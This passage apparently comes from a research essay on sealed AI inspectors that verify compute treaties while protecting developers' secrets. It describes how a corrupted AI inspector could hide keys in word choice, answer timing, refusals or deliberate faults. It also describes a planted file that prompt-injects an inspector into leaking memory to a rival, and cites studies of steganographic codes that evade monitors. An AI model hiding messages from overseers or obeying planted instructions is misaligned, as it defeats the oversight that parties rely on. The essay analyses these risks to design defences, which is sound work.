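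Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips and to write codewords such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Receiver knew four codewords and the Sentinel knew none, and 0.29 when the Sentinel knew two of the four. In another, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher. The gap grew with training, but it was smaller when the Sentinel was also based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on GPT-5. Models from the same family may therefore read some of each other's codes without being taught them, which is another reason to choose the five voters from different makers.

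The gap measures how well a text hides information, but a text can leak a great deal without hiding anything. If the inspector's report named the recipe, both readers would benefit equally and the gap would be zero. In one of the experiments, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and then to base its decision on the summary. The tone helped to predict the decision, but an untrained model could use it just as well, so there was no positive gap. A developer therefore needs both the gap and the measures of leakage.

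The result also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues encoded texts with a cipher that changes letters but not digits. The gap was close to zero when readers had to solve arithmetic problems and large when they had to find certain remarks in the text. Similarly, a developer who tests only whether a report reveals its training recipe would miss a hidden encryption key.

A bigger obstacle for a developer is that the method needs access to the Receiver. The developer can give the report to a copy of the inspector and see whether it guesses the secret better than an equally capable model from another maker. This could expose a code that the inspector itself can read, but not one whose key only the treaty partner holds. The method also misses messages that become useful only later, such as a training recipe the partner might use for its next model.

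A developer could have a second model paraphrase the report, which would destroy a code based on word pairs. Some codes would survive, such as one based on which facts the report includes. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser that almost eliminated the gap by making the hidden content plain to the Sentinel. This is useful for monitoring a model's reasoning, but in a confidential inspection it would help only if the developer read the paraphrase first and stopped the secret from leaving.

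### The case for written reports

Fixed verdicts work only if the parties already know what to ask. Suppose the developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then continues training it in a second run of the same size. Neither run exceeds 10^26, so an inspector that checks only whether any single run did will return "pass". In a written report, it could mention that the second run started from the first run's weights and that the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. The parties could get part of this benefit by adding a fixed question, such as whether the inspector found anything else relevant to the treaty's purpose. A "yes" would lead to a human investigation, but the question is so vague that a dishonest inspector could choose the answer freely.

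For many of the most serious risks from AI, nobody yet knows how to write the questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing when the risk is that humans lose control of AI. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that people don't have to rely on an expert's opaque judgement. The argument is much weaker for a limit on computing power, because an inspector can check the logged usage against a fixed number.

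Written reasons also preserve distinctions that a verdict loses. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but questioned whether the models had stayed below the early-warning threshold. If METR could only have given a pass or fail on whether the risk was low, it would have answered "pass", and its doubts about the threshold would have gone unreported.

Reasons also make mistakes easier to correct. If an inspector misreads 6 × 10^25 in a log as 6 × 10^26, anyone who sees its reasoning can quickly find the error. Rowstron's design protects the secrets by giving the reasoning only to the inspected party. But while a developer will challenge a mistaken "fail", it has an incentive to keep quiet about a mistaken "pass". Someone the requesting party trusts also has to see the reasoning to catch mistaken passes.

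### How outside assessors publish today

AI companies are already negotiating with human assessors over written reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what assessors inside a company should see or how they should report it. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, although the heads of both companies had publicly supported editorial independence. The companies feared that assessors would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work and barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can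 overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their publications. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

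A right to redact can be very broad. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see roughly how much of the argument was missing.

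OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. It can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

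Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

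The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public report could not include that finding. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see them. A treaty could copy this arrangement by sending verdicts to the requesting party and written reports to a joint body. But rival states would have to agree on the body's members, who could leak whatever they read.

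A company that reads a report before publication is in the position of Simmons's host. It can remove any secret it recognises, but it cannot detect a message hidden in the choice of words. This hardly matters with human assessors, because a disloyal one could tell a rival what they had seen anyway. But an AI inspector in sealed hardware may have no other way to get a secret out, so a free-form report would give it a channel that the hardware was meant to block.

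## What timing, refusals and failures reveal

A one-word verdict can carry little hidden information, but the requesting party also sees when it arrives, whether the inspector refuses to answer, and whether the system fails.

### Messages in the time of arrival

If the inspector may take up to a day over each query and the requesting party notes the hour at which each verdict arrives, the 24 possible hours can add log2 24, or 4.6 bits, to each verdict. Over forty verdicts, timing can carry about 183 bits, more than twice the 80 bits that the verdicts themselves can carry. The total of 263 bits is enough to hold a 256-bit key. To send it, a corrupted inspector would only have to wait the right number of hours before each answer. With one-minute slots instead of hourly ones, it could send the same message in about eight hours.

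An honest inspector also leaks information through timing, because more extensive searches take longer, as they did in Rowstron's audit of the system's own code. Anyone who times the answers can estimate how much the inspector had to read. If an inspector goes through training logs in date order and stops at the first violation, a quick "fail" suggests that the violation occurred early. The requesting party has the inspector's program, so it can run the program on its own files beforehand and learn which delays go with which kinds of material.

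Rowstron argues that irregular network delays between the inspector and a remote model help hide these differences. The delays blur a single measurement, but they average out if the requesting party can ask similar questions several times. If the model runs on the inspector's own machine, there are no network delays to mask the differences, and the machine's host can time the processor directly. Rowstron leaves full protection against this to future work.

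### What encrypted traffic gives away

An inspector that uses a remote model also exposes its network traffic. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from these. They sent 28 commercial language models a hundred versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet size and timing alone.

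For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. They extrapolated because the experiment had far too few unrelated questions to test such a rare topic directly. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing did. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the size of a packet shows the length of a word or part of a word.

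McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences on models from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini family. They scored the classifier on a scale where guessing gets about 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Adding random padding to each packet lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although this worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough against current attacks.

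Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured such leakage in bits. Their eavesdropper tried to identify which of ten models was answering, a secret of 3.32 bits. They estimated that the gaps between packets revealed 1.68 bits and the sizes of packet bursts revealed 3.02 bits, though these figures cannot be added because the information overlaps. They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time. Without any information about sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so padding every packet to the same length would not hide what the agents were doing.

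Traffic reveals less when different jobs involve similar steps. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs by AI agents in five scenarios, including answering general questions, writing software and misusing computers. Thirteen existing classifiers identified the scenario with 43% to 73% accuracy. They often confused assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions, because both consist largely of searching and summarising. Four of the classifiers caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code, which looks like ordinary programming from outside.

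These results matter most for eavesdroppers who don't know what the inspection is about. The treaty partner wrote the question, so it already knows the topic and wants to know what the inspector found in the files. None of the three studies measured whether those findings leak, but they do show that encryption alone doesn't guarantee secrecy. Running the model and the inspector together in one sealed machine would remove most of this traffic, but Rowstron found that the models small enough for this were significantly less capable.

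### Why a refusal is an answer

If a developer has the inspector refuse any question whose answer would give away a secret, the refusal itself can give the secret away. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim analysed this problem for databases in a 2005 paper, *Simulatable Auditing*, and published a journal version, *Denials leak information*, in 2014.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and a program refuses any query whose answer would reveal one of them. Someone asks for the sum and learns that it is 15. They then ask for the largest number, and the program refuses. If the largest were 7, the program would have answered, because the asker could not tell which of the three it was. The answer would reveal a secret number only if the largest were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The asker can therefore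 infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

A refusal can also reveal secrets when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the program must not let anyone narrow any number down to a range of 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100, since any other sum would have been safe to release. The asker then learns that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second cannot be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

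The same thing can happen in the treaty inspection. Suppose the partner knows that the developer's largest run took between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations, and the inspector must refuse to give any answer that would leave the top of the range less than 1.5 times the bottom. The partner asks whether the run exceeded 7 × 10^25. The inspector can answer if the truth is "no", because that leaves a range of 4 to 7 × 10^25, but must refuse if the truth is "yes", because that leaves only 7 to 8 × 10^25. The partner can therefore read a refusal as "yes".

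A refusal that depends on the protected material has to count as another permitted answer. With five answers instead of four, forty queries can leak at most 93 bits, up from 80.

### Refusals that reveal nothing

Kenthapadi and colleagues solve this by basing the decision to refuse only on what the asker already knows. Such a refusal is called simulatable, because the asker could predict it from the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without seeing any of the data. In the treaty example, the inspector would refuse, without checking which answer was true, because one of the two possible answers would narrow the range too far. The partner could have predicted this refusal, so it learns nothing from it.

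This protection makes the inspector less useful. The developer's largest run took 6 × 10^25 operations, so the true answer was a harmless "no", but the inspector must now withhold it. Similarly, once someone knows the sum of three numbers, the program must always refuse to give the largest, even though the answer would be safe for almost any three numbers.

The rule can even block the question the treaty exists to answer. Suppose the partner's range is 5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, and it asks whether the run exceeded the limit of 10^26. A "yes" would leave a range of 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26, which is too narrow, so the inspector would have to refuse whether or not the developer had complied. The parties could exempt that question, but the developer would then have to accept whatever the answer revealed.

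Strict rules work especially badly for yes-or-no facts. Shmatikov points out that a count of such facts always has a possible answer that would expose them all. If someone asks how many of two training runs used a forbidden method, an answer of "none" or "two" reveals whether each run used it. An inspector that refused whenever some possible answer would expose a run would therefore have to refuse every such count. A more practical rule might tolerate a small chance of exposure, provided that the inspector estimated this chance without looking at the files.

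A language model that has read the files is a poor judge of whether to refuse, because their contents may influence its decision. It would be safer if a separate program, with access only to the questions and earlier answers, decided before the inspector opened the files. But that program can't account for what the partner has learned elsewhere. If the partner had already learned from satellite images that the run exceeded 6.5 × 10^25 operations, a "no" to the question about 7 × 10^25 would reveal the size almost exactly, while the program would still treat the range as wide.

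### Leaking by deliberate fault

A failure can reveal information much as a refusal can. Attackers can extract keys from smart cards by disturbing the chip during a calculation and studying the wrong results. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described an attack that defeats the obvious defence of checking each result and releasing it only if it is correct.

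The attack depends on whether a disturbance affects the final result. Suppose the chip carries out a step every time but uses its result only when the next digit of the key is 1. The attacker disturbs that step. If the digit is 0, the chip discards the damaged result and produces a correct answer. If the digit is 1, the answer is wrong and the check blocks it. The attacker never sees a wrong answer but learns the digit from whether an answer appears.

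In an inspection, the partner could arrange a fault in advance by supplying a rigged computer. In Cankaya's design, each side has a computer that checks the same evidence, and a result leaves only if the two computers' results match. The partner's computer can read the developer's secrets but can't send them out directly, because the developer's computer would not produce the same output. It can still signal the partner by giving a wrong result on purpose, because the partner will notice that no verdict has arrived.

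Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per deliberate fault, and proposes that the two sides agree on a fault rate above which they investigate. One bit is correct for a single check, which either returns a verdict or doesn't. Over many checks, a fault can leak much more, because the disloyal computer chooses which check to spoil, just as a disloyal inspector can choose where to place a false alarm. One fault among a million checks could leak about 20 bits.

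The cap also has to leave room for innocent failures. Suppose the system makes 10,000 checks a month and one in 1,000 fails by accident. A normal month would have about ten failures, and a cap of 20 would lead to a needless investigation only about once in fifty years. Even though this cap allows only 0.2% of checks to fail, the pattern of failures could carry as much as 205 bits, because there are so many ways to choose which checks fail. A disloyal computer would leak less than this, since accidental failures would use up part of the allowance and garble some of the message.

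Releasing results once a day, and withholding the whole day's batch after any disagreement, would reduce the ceiling on leakage to about 30 bits a month. Accidental failures would then hold up more than a quarter of the batches. Repeating the failed checks would recover the lost verdicts, but the delay could itself reveal information. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries the parties should accept.

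A fault allowance can also help a cheating developer. If the developer's computer finds that a verdict will be "fail", it can disagree on purpose to block the verdict, and the developer can blame a technical error. A lower cap on faults reduces the number of violations the developer can hide this way. But a low cap can also increase disclosure, because investigators may need to see more of the protected material to tell sabotage from accident.

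### Parallel computers and controlled release

Cankaya's design uses at least three computers to evaluate the evidence, including one trusted by the developer, one by the treaty partner and one by a third party. The computers come from different suppliers, run different software, and sit in separate sealed-off enclosures inside the developer's facility. All of them receive the same inputs, and a result leaves only if their outputs match.

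If all three computers must agree, a single compromised one can block any verdict but can't force a false one. If two are enough, it can't block a verdict on which the others agree, but it can decide the result whenever they differ. Requiring all three to agree is therefore better at preventing leaks, while a majority vote is better at withstanding deliberate faults.

The main costs are buying three sets of equipment and having different teams write the software for each independently, since a flaw common to all three computers would defeat the comparison. The computers must also produce identical outputs. Cankaya argues that computers can repeat an AI calculation exactly, even on different hardware, if the developer records enough detail about how it ran. But if language models judging loosely worded questions were as inconsistent as Rowstron's inspector, honest disagreements would quickly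 use up the fault allowance.

Checking that the computers agree verifies a message's content but not how it travels. Cankaya therefore adds a glass splitter that copies everything leaving the enclosure to both sides. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it, and the developer can compare each outgoing message with its own calculation. That comparison needs a fixed message format. Otherwise, a monitor may be unable to detect a private fact hidden in normal-looking messages, as Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues showed in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026).

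The partner's computer might also hide information in the brightness, wavelength or timing of the light that carries a correct message. To remove such signals, a device under the developer's control converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as fresh light, in batches or after random delays. A second splitter shows the partner's computer what the device sent, so the developer cannot alter a verdict unnoticed. Cankaya's network monitors leave the time out of their messages because the last digits of a precise time could also hide information. Each side records the time of arrival itself.

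Batches and random delays both slow verdicts down, and neither completely removes the timing signal. A random delay of up to an hour largely hides a difference of a few seconds but doesn't hide a difference of a day. If verdicts go out in a batch every midnight, a computer can still send one bit by finishing just before or just after midnight. The developer also controls the sending device and could hold back a "fail", so the parties would need a deadline after which a missing verdict leads to an investigation.

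Secrets might also escape as radio waves, sound or small changes in the power supply. For the developer's ordinary servers, Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would be far too loose for the computers that evaluate the evidence, since a channel of 1,000 bits per second could carry 80 bits in less than a tenth of a second. These computers need much stricter isolation, which is easier to provide because they might fill only three server racks.

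### Fixed response times

A simpler way to prevent leaks through timing is to deliver every verdict after the same delay. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes, for example, but did not build this into the prototype. A program separate from the inspector would have to hold each verdict until the time was up, because a corrupted inspector could release it early or late.

At 20 minutes each, forty queries would take more than 13 hours, far longer than any of Rowstron's test audits. The requesting party could save time by sending all its questions at once, but then it could not use one answer to choose the next question. A three-minute delay would shorten the session to two hours, and it would have been long enough for all the simple questions that Rowstron's inspector answered about the system's own code.

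If the delay is short, the inspector is more likely to miss the deadline. If its verdict then arrives late, the requesting party learns that the search took unusually long. The program could send "unsure" at the deadline instead. That still reveals something about the files, but "unsure" is one of the four permitted answers, so the leak stays within the 80 bits. However, a dishonest developer could turn a "fail" into an "unsure" by making its files slow to search.

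A fixed delay hides the length of the search from someone who sees only the verdict, but the company hosting the machine can still see when the processor is busy and when the inspector contacts a remote model. To hide this too, the inspector would have to keep working and sending dummy traffic until the deadline, so every query would use as much computation and network traffic as the longest one allowed.

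## What the inspector keeps after an inspection

A developer can still lose its secrets if a copy of its files survives the inspection, even if it pads every message and delays every verdict. The 80-bit ceiling covers only what the requesting party receives during a session. Someone who later steals the inspector's records may be able to read whole files. Copies can survive in the model's working context, logs, the long-term memory that some AI agents have, search indexes, and the weights of any model trained on the records.

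### Working context and its cache

When an inspector reads a file, the text goes into its context, which is everything the model takes into account when it produces the next word. The computer also stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. These results depend on the text, so they need the same protection as the files.

Both normally disappear when a session ends and the computer reuses the space. But some services keep the cache for a while so that later requests beginning with the same text run faster. If customers share a cache, one of them can infer from an unusually quick response that someone else has submitted the same text. A confidential inspection therefore needs its own cache, which the inspector discards at the end.

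In Rowstron's design, everything the inspector holds lasts for only one session. Attestation is good evidence of deletion if the parties have checked that the inspector's program saves nothing, the hardware is sound, and the model runs inside that hardware.

### A small model inside or a large one outside

Rowstron describes two ways of running the model. In the local mode, a small open model such as Llama-8B runs inside the sealed environment, and the files never leave it. In the remote mode, the inspector sends what it reads to a frontier model such as Gemini 3 over an encrypted connection, and the model's provider can read everything sent.

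Rowstron tested only the remote mode. Each of the 21 audits involved between 204 and 1,046 requests to list, read or search files, and the provider could see whatever the inspector passed on from the results. The prototype's accuracy was therefore measured in the less private mode, and nobody has measured how much accuracy the local mode would lose on the same task.

In the remote mode, the inspected party chooses the provider and supplies the account key, so it can rely on any confidentiality agreement it already has with that provider. That may be enough for a company whose software has nothing to do with AI, but it is much less reassuring for a leading AI developer, because the providers of the best models are its competitors.

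A provider may log requests to investigate misuse or repair faults, and a legal order can override its promise to delete the logs. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. An outside auditor could check a provider's deletion procedures, but nobody can prove that no copy exists on computers they don't control. Rowstron expects providers to soon offer frontier models inside sealed hardware, which would remove most of this problem without reducing capability.

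The tools the inspector uses to reach the files can also keep logs. In the prototype, these tools run on the inspected party's own computers, so their logs stay with that party.

### Long-term memory

Many AI agents save their past tasks and solutions, and look up similar ones when they get a new task. An inspector with such a memory could notice that a new series of questions continues an old one, or use what it learned about one developer's tricks to catch the next. But the inspector could also carry the first developer's secrets into the second developer's building.

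*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang et al., 2025) tested how easily an ordinary user can extract saved records. It used two agents based on GPT-4o, each with a memory of 200 past queries. One agent answered questions about hospital records, and the other shopped online. For each new request, the hospital agent retrieved the four most similar saved records as examples, and the shopping agent retrieved three. The attacker asked for these examples in a form that suited the agent's normal work. The shopping agent could only search and click, so the attacker told it to enter the examples in the search box.

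Thirty such prompts extracted 50 of the 200 queries from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents had retrieved only 55 and 27 different records, so almost every record they retrieved was leaked. Increasing the hospital agent's memory from 50 records to 500 raised the number extracted only from 31 to 59, because each prompt could still retrieve only four records.

These agents kept all their users' records together. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack that works through an agent's external tools even when each user's records are kept separate. The attack uses the agent's memory to keep influencing it in later sessions. It extracted up to 80% of the records when there was no limit on the user requests that triggered it, and 47% with 20 requests.

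An inspector would be vulnerable to this kind of attack because the inspected party supplies the inspector's tools. Suppose an inspector with a long-term memory visits one developer in March and a rival in April. The rival plants a file telling the inspector to search for whatever it learned in March, and the inspector's search terms go to the rival's computer. The filter that limits verdicts to one word doesn't help, because it checks only what goes to the requesting party. If the inspector starts every inspection with an empty memory, as Rowstron's does, the rival has nothing to extract.

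### Search indexes and visible channels

An agent often searches a large collection using an index that stores passages from the files, along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Deleting the files does not delete the passages in the index. In Rowstron's prototype, the inspected party builds the index and keeps it on its own machines, so the inspector has no index to delete. An inspector that built its own index would have to keep it in sealed memory and erase it with everything else.

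In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared leakage from agent memory, a search index and tools. They sent 30 attack prompts to each system, ran every test five times, and repeated the comparison with five models. They counted an item as leaked if the attacker could recover it from something visible, such as an answer or the text the agent sent to a tool. The ranges below are for the five models.

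| Route | Attempts that leaked at least one item | Attempts that leaked every item the agent had retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | 100% | 100% |
| Search index | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Text sent to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Results returned by a tool | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The index in this test covered only five documents, so the result is weak evidence about an index of a whole company's files. The attack also relied on explicit requests for hidden material. When Huang and colleagues removed these from the tool prompts, at most 7% of attempts leaked anything. An honest user would therefore seldom come across someone else's data.

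They also read 200 of the outputs themselves and found useful private information in 100. In 12 of those, the automatic check had found no exact match because the agent had reworded or shortened the material. A filter that looks for exact passages from the protected files would miss these leaks.

### What weights can hold

Inspection records can also end up in a model's weights if someone trains on them later, perhaps to make the inspector better at its job. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store in this way. For a piece of data x, a reference model θ that knows only general patterns, and a trained model θ̂, they define unintended memorisation as

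H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

Here H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that someone could write using the models listed. If a passage takes 1,000 bits to describe with the reference model alone and 400 bits with both models, the trained model has memorised 600 bits of it.

To find the maximum, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Memorisation rose with the amount of data and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest listed capacity measurement is for a model with 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a large model is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could memorise about 5.4 billion bits, which is more than the total of about 3.1 billion bits in the 21 code repositories in Rowstron's test.

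How much a model memorises of a file depends on what else it trains on. With ordinary text, models memorise until they reach their capacity and then rely more on general patterns. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average item was included. Inspection records, however, would be a small, specialised collection, and a model trained further on them could remember a great deal.

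Removing the material from a model, which researchers call machine unlearning, is difficult. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers use the term too loosely, and that a model has unlearned something only if it is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Many tests check only that the model no longer discloses the material, and a model can pass such a test while still containing it.

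Compressing a model can bring back material it had unlearned. To save memory, companies often round each weight to one of 16 values, so that it fits in 4 bits. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that the change disappears if the weight rounds to the same value before and after unlearning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the typical change at about one millionth, while the rounding intervals are about 840 millionths wide.

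*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Compressing the models to 4 bits restored forgotten content even in those that had passed an audit at 16-bit precision, while 8-bit compression was harmless. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery rates above 80% in some settings and proposes a method whose changes are more likely to survive rounding. But *DurableUn* found no method that combined thorough forgetting, good performance on other tasks and resistance to compression. An auditor would therefore need to test a model in every form that anyone might run.

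It is much easier to show that nobody has trained the inspector at all. The parties can record a fingerprint of its weights before the first inspection and another before the second. If the two match, its weights have stored nothing from the first inspection. A provider could still have trained other models on its logs.

### Why forgetting can encourage disclosure

A developer has less reason to hide things from an inspector if it can rely on the inspector to forget them. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the sale of inventions. An inventor has to explain an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor can then use the idea without paying. An inventor who foresees this reveals nothing, so no deal takes place.

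Suppose an inventor has an idea worth $10 million with an investor's help and $4 million without it. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a sealed environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea, the investor's agent assesses it, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the environment releases the idea and the payment together, and if they don't, it deletes everything.

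In the model that Stephenson and colleagues use, the agents split the $6 million gain equally, so the inventor receives $7 million and the investor keeps $3 million. In general, an inventor who could get a fraction α of the value without the investor receives (1 + α)/2 of the full value. Because the payment rises with the value that the inventor's agent reveals, and a failed negotiation leaks nothing, the inventor does best by disclosing everything.

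This result assumes that the agents serve their owners' interests and that the sealed hardware is secure. Stephenson and colleagues partly relax both assumptions. The agents can make mistakes if the investor sets a maximum price and the inventor's agent can refuse a low offer. In one example, the maximum price lets the investor's agent make errors 50% larger before the investor expects to lose money.

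To allow for imperfect hardware, they divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach, and C is the penalty, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

C × k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With three providers, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, the limit is $210 million. That would cover many inventions, but not the $10 billion model in the earlier example. An inventor with a secret worth more than the limit should reveal only part of it. The formula assumes that somebody can make the thief pay the penalty, which is doubtful if the thief is a government.

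The argument supports giving a forgetful inspector wide access during inspections. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who verifies that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, then finds out after paying that it is an elephant. An inspector that can read everything is less likely to make such a mistake than one that checks only a few chosen properties.

The comparison doesn't hold for a developer who has broken the rules. An inventor wants the investor to see what the idea is worth, but a cheating developer loses from disclosure even if the inspector keeps only the verdict "fail". Deletion removes only an honest developer's reason to hide files, so the treaty partner still needs a way to check that the files are complete.

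### Whether an agent can tell that it is in a sealed environment

A developer might have its own AI agent deal with the inspector and decide how much to reveal. The agent would then need to know whether the inspector was running in a sealed environment. A language model cannot observe the hardware, so it has to rely on the evidence in its context.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how models respond to such evidence. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions about ten inventions. Each model handled each invention five times under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored every reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

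| What the prompt and the attestation tool told the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.303 |
| The environment is sealed, with no proof | 0.445 |
| The environment is sealed, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The environment is sealed, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by 47%, and a passed check raised it by only another 5%. The models responded very differently to a passed check. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71%. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed.

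Bottazzi and Park did not use sealed hardware, and their attestation tool only returned true or false. An agent could reasonably distrust such a tool, so low disclosure was not always a mistake. The experiment also assumes that models reveal more when they judge the environment safe. Still, an attacker could have got more information from the average model just by claiming the environment was sealed. In Rowstron's prototype, ordinary software checks the attestation before any files move, which is much safer than leaving the decision to a language model.

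### Why someone has to keep records

If the inspector deleted everything after an inspection, its mistakes could not be corrected. A developer appealing a "fail" verdict could not show that the inspector had misread a log. If engineers discovered in June that the inspector misreads one log format, nobody could tell which of the spring's verdicts were wrong. Deleting everything when the two sides disagree works well for the sale of an invention, but it would be a bad rule for inspections, because disputed verdicts need evidence the most.

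Cankaya also sees records as a deterrent to cheating. If the parties can re-examine old evidence with newer software, a developer that hides a violation has to fool future inspectors as well as the present one.

Rowstron leaves most of the records with the inspected party. The inspected party keeps an "evidence locker", a log of every message, which it can add to but not alter, and shares it only when strictly necessary, such as in a court case. Of these records, the requesting party receives only the encrypted final report, which contains the full exchange and the inspector's reasoning.

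If the requesting party is given an encrypted copy, the developer can never take it back, so a stolen key or a future method of breaking the encryption would expose everything in it. The requesting party cannot use the copy as evidence if the developer refuses to decrypt it or says it has lost the key. The parties could split the key among the developer, the treaty partner and a neutral body, so that any two could open the report. The developer could then no longer block an appeal, but it would have to trust the neutral body not to side with the partner improperly.

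### Records that stay with the developer

In Cankaya's design, the developer stores the records and sends the treaty partner only their hashes, which are short fingerprints, so not even encrypted records leave the developer's facility. The partner can later pick some hashes and demand a check. The developer must then give the matching records to the evaluation computers inside its facility. It fails the check if a record is missing or no longer matches its hash.

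This arrangement handles the conflict between deletion and accountability better than the alternatives, because the partner holds nothing it could decrypt later and the developer cannot change past records undetected. But as with the signed certificates, the partner could work out a short record, such as the size of a training run, by trying every plausible value. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

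A hash can prove that a record has not changed since the hash was made, but not that the record was true. Cankaya therefore has separate devices compute the hashes from the data that crosses the network. Without such devices, a developer could commit to false logs and keep producing those same logs for years.

The developer could also destroy a record and hope that nobody asks for it. If it destroys 1% of its records, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record. If it destroys a single record among a million, they will almost certainly miss it. A partner that suspects a violation on a particular date should therefore ask for that date's records.

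Keeping records also creates risks. In Cankaya's system, the records include customer data and business secrets, some of which the developer might otherwise have deleted. A large archive attracts thieves, and a customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased. The parties would need to agree on how long to keep each kind of record and how to handle erasure requests.

Repeating an old inspection also requires the same inspector. A provider may withdraw a remote model after a year or two, and a newer model might reach a different verdict for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The parties can archive a local open model along with its program, which is another advantage of the local mode.

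### Proving that a computer's memory is empty

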